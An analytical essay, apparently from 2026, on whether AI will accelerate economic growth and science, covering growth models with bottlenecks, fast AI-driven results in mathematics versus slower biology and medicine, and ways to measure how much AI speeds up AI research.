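Computers seem to have followed this pattern. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US private-sector income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3%. The overall decline is what we would expect if the elasticity is below 1. But this is only one technology, and data from the late 1990s alone would have suggested the opposite.

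### Models in which bottlenecks restrain growth

Aghion and colleagues argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. In their model, automation can continue for a very long time without accelerating growth. Each newly automated task raises the share of income that goes to machines, while the falling price of what machines make lowers it, and the two effects can balance.

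As a rough example, suppose that each year machines take over 2% of the tasks people still do, and do them at no cost. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and displaced workers don't move to other tasks, output rises by about 2% a year. People do half of all tasks after 34 years and about an eighth after a century, but growth never speeds up. The model still allows explosive growth if AI takes over all the work, including coming up with new ideas.

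Jones and Tonetti's model also lets machines improve over time and makes the pace of automation depend on research, which machines can do too. They first apply it to US private business since 1950, and estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs.

A firm usually hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gains come later, because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (growth in output that more labour or capital doesn't explain) would have been lost by 2023, even with today's machines. AI might not fit this pattern, since a new model that can do a job for a hundredth of a salary brings a large gain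 on the first day.

The historical estimates depend heavily on how quickly businesses automated, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each decade. When they halve that estimate, the 3.6-point gap almost disappears. Their paper is marked as preliminary.

They then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the pattern of automation seen across the whole private sector. Annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

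Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. If x is the percentage of those tasks automated each year, and people get 0.5% better at the rest, the model's condition for an explosion is approximately

(0.5 + x/(1−σ)) / 3 > 1

where 3 is the economy's initial growth rate in percent. With σ at 0.3, the private-sector pace of 1.7% gives a value of about 1, and the computer industry's pace of 4% gives about 2. The threshold is at 1.75%, so history is almost on it. As with returns to research only slightly above 1, though, crossing the threshold by a small margin leads to an acceleration that takes generations to notice.

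In the slower simulation, early data also reveal little about how growth will eventually turn out. Jones and Tonetti ran it under three assumptions: people keep 3% of tasks forever, machines eventually take over every task, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth falls back to a low rate if people keep some tasks and becomes explosive if they keep none, but the paths look the same for about 75 years.

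*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between economists and AI companies to these bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, Bayesian Investor accepts the bottlenecks but rejects the forecast, predicting growth of at least 30% by 2040. The main reason is that Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does.

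The assumed pace of automation seems to be the right part of the model to question. Decades of research on how firms substitute machines for workers give the elasticity some support, but the pace is based on tractors, assembly lines and office computers. AI that could learn most remote jobs within a few years would automate work many times faster than even the computer industry's 4% a year. The model is good evidence that partial automation has modest effects, but we can't use it to predict how long automation will remain partial.

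Bottlenecks limit harm from AI less than they limit growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single weak link can be very costly. An AI that is superhuman only at software would do little for growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

### When research in one sector helps the others

A sector can also raise productivity elsewhere by making research there easier. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, presents a growth model built around such links.

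In one model, automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

Gains that spread between two fields can sustain an acceleration that neither field could sustain alone. As a simplified example, suppose that each time software and chips both double in efficiency, the next doubling in each takes twice as much research. If better software makes software researchers only 1.6 times as productive, progress in software alone would slow down. If better chips also make them 1.3 times as productive, they become 1.6 × 1.3, or about 2.1, times as productive overall, and progress speeds up. If the same is true of chip research, both fields accelerate.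 An estimate of returns to research for software alone would miss this.

When Davidson and colleagues set the model to match trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. In economics, a singularity means output becomes infinite at a finite date. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if further tasks are automated quickly enough.

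Because of that last condition, the two sides disagree less than their forecasts suggest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes the same contrast in its review of this research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, slow human tasks hold growth back, while in Davidson and colleagues' model, fast automation overcomes the bottlenecks. Both models allow explosive growth and differ mostly in how much automation they assume at the start. Neither can show whether AI companies are about to automate all of software research.

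The six years also come from what Davidson and colleagues call a simple simulation. Ord's point about the time each generation of AI takes applies here too, since no real economy reaches infinite output. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the assumption in standard growth models that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into separate tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI still thinks automated research would probably lead to an explosion, so this argument is more about timing than about whether one will happen.

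### Robots, factories and ordinary jobs

Growth could also accelerate without automated research. Today, if a country keeps building machines, it eventually runs short of people to operate them, and each extra machine adds less to output. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, that shortage would disappear. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many models and concludes that fully automating production would by itself have dramatic effects.

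In an economy of this kind, the stock of machines grows each year by

share of output invested × output per unit of capital − share of machines that wear out

Jones and Tonetti assume that in today's economy people invest 20% of output, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If machines alone could produce as much, the formula would give annual growth of 3%, no faster than now. If their owners invested half of output, growth would be 15%. If each unit of capital also produced twice as much, growth would be 35%, and the economy would double in a little over two years. Full automation therefore allows very fast growth, but the speed depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines.

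Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. They expect AI to direct human workers first, and robots to take over the physical work later. The first stage would be much quicker than if it had to wait for robots, because the workforce already exists.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs across the economy rather than from automating research. They say formal research accounts for only part of past productivity growth, and that much of the rest came from building up capital. They also think research jobs require so many different abilities that AI able to do all of those jobs could already do most others. If they are right, growth would start to accelerate across the economy before research is fully automated, or at least at the same time.

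Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates lend this some support, because most of the growth they measure came from using machines for more tasks. But somebody had to invent those machines, and the division of credit between invention and spread depends partly on accounting choices. Erdil and Barnett's argument about the range of abilities also seems stronger for chemistry than for AI research. Chemists have to handle equipment and samples, while AI researchers do nearly everything on a computer, much of it in code that is easy to check. AI could plausibly automate AI research long before it could run a warehouse.

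### What could change first

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is about which effect of AI will transform the world first. It describes three possible orders of events and what someone might prepare for in each.

| Order | The world just before AGI | Worth preparing now |
|---|---|---|
| A silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, because AI has had only modest effects | Ways to automate AI safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
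| A turbocharged economy | Faster research, new technologies, many redundancies, and governments struggling to keep up | Laws and technical systems for AI agents of roughly human ability |
| Better collective reasoning | People find information, make decisions and coordinate through AI, for better or worse | Ways to tell which AI tools are trustworthy, and plans that need large-scale cooperation |

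In the turbocharged economy scenario, an intelligence explosion still happens, but only after society has had experience with human-level AI. If collective reasoning improves first, governments and companies may understand their situation much better by the time the most powerful systems arrive. But the tools that improve collective reasoning could also mislead people on a large scale.

Forethought suggests several factors for predicting the order in which changes arrive, including the abilities a change requires, whether there is a shorter route to it, investment, and political resistance. Some technologies spread quickly once they work, while others need years of refinement or new infrastructure. The use of one technology may also imply that another is probably in use. People can also influence the order deliberately. A funder who thinks a silent explosion is the most dangerous path could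 fund tools for better decisions so that they arrive sooner.

Forethought isn't convinced by either of two reasons for planning only for the silent explosion. It doubts that AI will reach superhuman ability too quickly for anything else to change first, because existing AI already seems close to being able to cause large changes and technologies rarely improve in big jumps. It also doubts that people preparing now could help most in a silent explosion. Early work might have unusual influence because few others would be paying attention, but in practice those who try often aren't well placed to help. Forethought notes that only people alive before the first transformation can shape it, whereas later ones will attract far more attention, including from AI researchers.

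The case for preparing for several orders is stronger than the case for any one of them, and Forethought says it is more confident in the question than in its tentative answers. It leaves out that bottlenecks, usually cited as a reason to expect slow change, also make a silent explosion more likely relative to a turbocharged economy. The whole economy speeds up only once AI has dealt with most of its bottlenecks, while an intelligence explosion in software requires dealing with the bottlenecks in only one field. Bottlenecks in nursing and construction can hold back GDP without holding back an AI company. But a shortage of computing power could hold back the company, so this doesn't make a silent explosion likely.

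### Why daily life has changed so little

In July 2026, the economist Noah Smith asked on his blog, Noahpinion, why such capable AI had made so little difference to ordinary life. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years. Most people were using AI every day, but they still commuted, sat at computers and collected their pay. Productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and slightly more Americans drove long-distance lorries than a decade earlier.

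The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other bottlenecks for limiting gains. Others suspect that intelligence has diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which leaves little to improve once the ball is nearly a sphere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think human performance is already close to the limit in many important tasks because chance decides so much of the outcome. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

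This limit can be stated more precisely for chaotic systems, where a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days, however clever the forecaster is. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who says a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

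Even if all this is right, Smith thinks AI could still bring huge productivity gains, partly because people can copy it. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, while anyone with enough money can build another data centre and run more AI. A thousand AI systems, each only as clever as a good engineer, could do the work of a thousand more engineers. Diminishing returns to making one mind smarter don't imply the same for adding more minds, although bottlenecks limit those gains too.

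Bottlenecks explain much of what Smith describes without any special theory of intelligence. AI has made its most impressive progress in mathematics and software, which are small parts of the economy, and under the production function even unlimited gains there would have modest effects. Slow adoption must explain some of the rest, since companies take years to reorganise their work around any new technology. Diminishing returns seem the weakest explanation for now. They may well limit election forecasts, but they don't explain why little has changed in jobs where AI already does many of the tasks acceptably.

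A law firm that had used AI heavily for several years would help distinguish between these explanations. If slow adoption is the main reason, the firm should be handling far more cases than its rivals. If bottlenecks matter more, its lawyers would draft documents much faster, but their cases would still wait for courts and clients. If intelligence has diminishing returns, even an AI much smarter than the firm's best lawyers would win hardly any more cases.

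## Separate accelerations within science

A research project usually has five steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, testing it with an experiment or a proof, checking the result, and persuading other people to accept it. AI can speed up the thinking in every step, but scientists still have to wait for everything else, and what they wait for depends on the field.

| Field | Experiment or proof | Checking | Acceptance | What limits progress once thinking is cheap |
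|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A chain of reasoning | Experts read it, or software checks a formal version | Mathematicians understand it and use it | Human understanding |
| Computational science | A simulation, or an analysis of existing data | Researchers compare it with measurements | Other groups rely on its predictions | Computing power and good measurements |
| Laboratory biology | Work with cells and molecules | Another laboratory repeats it | Biologists build on it | Physical experiments |
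| Medicine | Trials on patients | Larger trials | Regulators approve it and doctors use it | Time for effects to appear in patients |

Suppose thinking, calculating and writing take up 90% of a mathematics project and 40% of a biology project (these figures are invented). If AI does this work ten times as fast, the mathematician finishes the project 5.3 times as fast and the biologist 1.6 times as fast. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the figures are 9.2 and 1.7. Better AI therefore widens the gap between the two fields, even if it speeds up this work equally in both.

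In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call a wider version of this "asymmetric acceleration". They expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, and point out that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that can't keep up with it. They imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 with all the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

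They expect research fields to diverge as well. Progress should speed up most where people can advance by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in high-energy physics and drug development. They based this prediction on general principles and had no figures for separate fields to support it.

Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments a field needs. If a biologist would have tested a hundred molecules and AI narrows the list to ten, the laboratory work falls by 90%, even though each test takes as long as before. This helps only when existing knowledge is good enough to rule out the other ninety. When several theories in physics fit everything measured so far, someone still has to build a machine to test where their predictions differ.

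### Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest candidate for a sector wave already underway. One sign is the rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best AI system scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it is no longer useful for comparing the best systems.

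The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the 50 original Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to score on, the best system of 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

The results look very different on problems nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdos* is a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each is a conjecture written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and the AI has to prove or disprove it. AI solved 2 of the 68 within the fixed budget.

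That 3% probably understates what AI can do in mathematics. The easiest Erdős problems had presumably been solved already, and a formal proof can be much harder to write than an ordinary one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep result, while the Lean version had to derive it from first principles because it wasn't yet in the standard library. The 97.6%, on the other hand, is weak evidence of how well AI can answer questions whose answers nobody knows.

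### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps made of polynomials. One such map takes two numbers, x and y, and returns x + y² and y. It is easy to undo, because subtracting the square of the second output from the first gives back x. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches area or volume around each point. For this map, it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

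In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map in three variables that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse.

The disproof is secure. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026), which uses Alpöge's map to settle most of a related problem, notes that anyone can check the disproof by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms it with the proof software Isabelle. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. The conjecture remains open for maps in two variables.

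It is less clear how impressive the discovery was. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who thought it was exactly what he would expect of AI, since there are a lot of polynomials and machines are good at checking them.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports a calculation by the mathematician Terence Tao that makes a blind search look unlikely. A polynomial in three variables with terms up to the seventh degree has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 360 coefficients to choose. Its determinant can have terms up to degree 18, which means 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero. That gives 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns, which a random choice would have practically no chance of satisfying.

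The discovery didn't need deep new theory. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found such a map without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows a way that uses only very elementary mathematics. Experts could have found a counterexample decades ago, and perhaps didn't because they were looking in the wrong places. The discovery is therefore good evidence that AI can find things specialists have missed for a long time, but weaker evidence that it can build new branches of mathematics.

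People also absorbed the result quickly. Gao says another mathematician had a geometric explanation within four days. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* mentions a report of tens of follow-up papers within a week, many written with help from AI.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) counts 40 groups outside pure mathematics, in theoretical computer science, which also relies on proofs.

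OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but hardly anyone had read the rest, so the true share with errors could be much higher.

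According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about a third of the results came with formal proofs. If someone writes a proof in Lean and the computer accepts it, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it can go wrong in unexpected ways.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions, is an example. The company released it in September with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. Anyone studying the paper was therefore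 trying to understand an argument that no computer had checked.

Physicists have approved another large claim without fully understanding it. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists compared the formal statement with the original problem and said in November that it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The members said they didn't claim to understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which nobody had yet published. The second half of the problem, the "mass gap", is still open. The physicist Edward Witten guesses that it is "pretty far off" because, unlike the first half, it has no earlier work for AI to build on.

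The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that his 17 million lines of Lean code had passed several independent checks, but that he had no readable proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut the code to 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000, and that a few leading mathematicians were beginning to understand the argument.

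### The limit moves to understanding

AI is also making mathematics much faster to check. In May 2026, Meta tried to translate 26 textbooks into formal code, but the code was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In early September, a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast.

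The same tools can check proofs written by people. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. It grew to more than 500 pages and remained hard to check until a computer verified it in November 2026. When the company Axiom Math formalised another very long proof, it reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

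That leaves understanding as the slow step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discusses the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. OpenAI's October release contained a proof with a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz told him it read like the work of someone on psychedelics. As far as he could tell, nobody had understood this proof or almost any of the others in the release.

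Tao, who had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until at least 2050, says of the proof in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." This seems to be the most serious objection to calling what is happening an acceleration of mathematics. If the purpose of a proof is to give people ideas they can use elsewhere, an unreadable proof is worth much less than a person's proof would have been.

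The Jacobian counterexample shows that mathematicians can sometimes understand a new result within days. But that was one short formula, and the few experts in each area will face hundreds of long proofs. AI may explain the proofs too. Tao used a chatbot when he worked out his own account of the counterexample.

It also isn't clear how much of the progress to credit to AI. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems and said there had been no progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. If people were already close to solving those two problems, AI brought the solutions forward by less time than the age of the problems suggests.

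Even so, there is strong evidence of a wave in AI's mathematical ability. In mid-2025, AI systems solved a twentieth of a hard test. A year later, they were settling famous open problems, and outsiders have confirmed several of the solutions. The evidence that human mathematics has sped up is much weaker. The companies chose which problems to try and which successes to announce, and they mostly used models that nobody else can run.

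### Laboratory biology

Laboratory work is very different, although the best experiment is already old. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a sequence of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. With so few successes, AI would have had to more than double the success rate before the researchers could confidently distinguish its effect from luck. The trial is decent evidence that AI didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

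The participants used models from mid-2025, now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The result is also weak evidence about experts. A beginner may fail because of clumsy pipetting or a contaminated dish, which written advice does little to prevent, while an experienced biologist might gain a lot from better ideas about what to test.

That second kind of help is hard to measure, as a discovery Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows. Reuters reported the company's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

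Both accounts could be true. The group may have chosen the question and done the experiments, and Claude may have supplied an idea that made sense of the results. Suppose this saved the group three months at the end of a project that would otherwise have taken four years and three months. Claude would deserve credit for an important step, but the project would have finished only about 6% sooner.

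A dated record of what the researchers told the model, and what they had already concluded, would settle some of this. A better test would be to give the same model only what was public before the group shared its findings, and see whether it reached the same conclusion. Without such evidence, readers can't tell from a headline about an AI discovery whether the model saved researchers four years of work or just made a useful suggestion at the right time.

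### Why medicine will lag

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. The first looks for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen volunteers. The second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. Testing whether a cancer drug helps people survive for five years takes at least five years.

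Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and test it in animals, and eight more for human trials and approval. If AI reduced the first stage to nothing, the drug would reach patients after eight years instead of twelve. A wave of discoveries in 2026 would reach hospitals around 2034, and anyone tracking only patients' health would see nothing unusual before then.

AI could also choose better drugs to test. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the share that succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, although the first would arrive no sooner. Trials can be shorter when researchers measure an early sign, such as the size of a tumour, but they must be confident that the sign predicts the outcomes patients care about.

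Results can take time to be accepted after the research is finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key American meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A month is short compared with eight years, but it would be most of the total time if everything else took a week.

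### Why paper counts mislead

Counting papers in each field is an unreliable way to look for these waves, because AI makes papers easier to write and their number can rise without any more discoveries. For example, the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release cover 372 groups of results, so counting manuscripts instead of groups would make progress look nearly twice as large.

Competition also affects when researchers publish. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result because they had heard rumours of an AI proof. Their paper appeared sooner, but their research hadn't necessarily gone any faster.

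Citations are supposed to correct for quality, but they take years to build up, so they can't show whether a field sped up recently. Peer review is quicker but already strained. If researchers submit 50% more papers and reviewers have no more time, each paper gets a third less attention. A rise in publications could then partly reflect weaker checking.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of AI-written text in about 2.1 million preprints posted from 2018 to mid-2024. They measured researchers' output before and after they apparently started using AI, and compared it with the output of similar researchers who hadn't. The AI users posted about a third more papers in an archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in archives for biology and social science.

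Quality became harder to judge because polished prose was no longer a sign of careful work in papers with signs of AI use. In those papers, complex writing went with a lower chance of later publication in a journal, whereas in other papers it went with a higher chance. AI users also cited a wider range of earlier work.

Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't, but research that relied on AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

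These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a scientist can read more widely while the whole field crowds into areas with plenty of data. The two studies also cover different tools. Hao and colleagues go back to the 1980s and include many older kinds of machine learning, while Kusumegi and colleagues look at chatbots. In both studies, ambitious scientists may have adopted AI first, so the threefold difference in output doesn't measure what AI would do for an average researcher. Either study is only weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

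### Better measures for each field

A useful measure has to follow the step that limits the field, and someone has to choose it before the results come in.

| Field | What to measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Share of a fixed list of open problems solved each year, and the time until independent experts can explain each solution | New theories and good new questions |
| Computational science | Accuracy of predictions that researchers register before anyone makes the measurement | Questions that nobody can yet measure |
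| Laboratory biology | Time from a hypothesis to a result that a second laboratory has reproduced | Findings that are too expensive to repeat |
| Medicine | Number of treatments that pass each phase, time spent in each, and patients' health | Benefits that take decades to appear |

People outside the AI companies should choose the list of mathematical problems and record every attempt and its cost. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems is helpful because it shows that most attempts didn't lead to a published result, but the company chose the problems itself.

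If AI is starting a wave in biology and medicine, laboratories should need less time to reach results that others can reproduce, and more drugs should pass phase II trials, well before patients live longer. If laboratories produce many more hypotheses but the time to a reproduced result stays the same, the extra hypotheses are probably waiting to be tested.

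## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI research needs no patients or cell cultures, and almost everything researchers do leaves a record on a computer. An acceleration should therefore be easier to measure here than in biology or medicine. AI companies publish plenty of figures, but these describe four different quantities:

- The share of work that AI does, such as the percentage of code it writes.
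- The uplift of individual researchers, or how much more each of them gets done with AI.
- The speed of the whole research process, or how quickly a company finds better ways to build AI.
- The speed of capability progress, or how quickly the company's best models improve.

Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A ten-day project now takes 2.8 days, 0.8 for the faster work and 2 for the rest, so the researcher is about 3.6 times as fast. The unchanged work limits the overall speedup, as bottlenecks do in the economy.

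The researcher also needs computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With no extra computing power, a 3.6-fold uplift makes software progress only about twice as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If software used to account for half to two-thirds of progress, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, models now improve 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before.

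| Quantity | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| Share of the work that AI makes ten times faster | 80% |
| Uplift of the researcher | 3.6 times |
| Speed of software progress | 2.0 times |
| Speed of capability progress | 1.5–1.7 times |

A company could truthfully announce any of these figures, but readers would be badly wrong to take "ten times faster" to mean the pace of AI progress.

### Code and the Automation Index

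Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited the company's figures, which came out days after it filed to go public.

Even if the figure is right, AI may not be saving researchers much time. If writing code used to take a fifth of a researcher's day and AI now does 80% of it, the researcher is only 1.19 times as fast, and has to spend some of the saved time checking the code. The measure is also close to its maximum. If Claude's share rose from 80% to 96%, people's share would shrink to a fifth of what it was, but a chart of Claude's share would show only a modest rise.

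The amount of code has no such ceiling. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity over quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' effective output under standard economic models. That assumption is a big one, because AI may use more lines for the same job, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

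Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the index could have the same blind spots. Outside experts could check this by rating a sample of the same work without knowing when Anthropic did it.

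A share like this can rise without AI replacing any human work. If a company has 100 projects and Claude starts 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the projects while people do exactly what they did before. If Claude instead took over 26% of people's existing work and needed no help, people could get 1.35 times as much done. The rise since February is evidence that how Anthropic works has changed, but we can't tell from it how much faster the research goes.

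### Testing developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure uplift more directly. In early 2025, METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them faster (METR, 2026).

METR started another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

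METR thinks the real gain was probably larger than measured. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that many developers would no longer work without AI, so they wouldn't join the comparison group.

If the people or tasks that benefit most from AI drop out of an experiment, it measures AI mainly where it helps least. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 60% on half of all tasks and by 5% on the other half. If developers keep the first half out of the experiment because they don't want to risk doing those tasks without AI, the measured saving is 5%, while the true average is 32.5%.

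Measuring time spent on a task also becomes harder when AI works in the background. If a developer starts three agents and answers email until they finish, it is unclear how much of that time to count toward each task. Bowley doubts that anyone can still run a good controlled experiment now that everyone uses AI. A company could still randomly choose which researchers get a new model first, but that would measure the new model's advantage over the old one, not over working without AI.

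The 19% slowdown is good evidence about how the tools of early 2025 affected skilled people working on code they knew well, but very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### Asking researchers how much AI helps

Anthropic also asks its staff to estimate their uplift from AI, and their estimates have risen quickly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a median uplift of 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

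These answers come from quick, informal polls. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also seen developers misjudge their own speed.

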